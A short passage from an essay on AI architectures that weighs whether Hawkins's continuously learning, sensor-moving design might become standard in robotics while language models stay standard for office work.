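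Hawkins's design could still matter where today's models are weakest. In robotics, for example, a machine that learns continuously by moving its sensors might cope better with new tasks. If such machines became standard in robotics while language models remained standard for office work, there would be two widely shared designs, each universal within its own kind of work. Hawkins's economic argument would then be correct, but his argument about the brain would be only partly correct.
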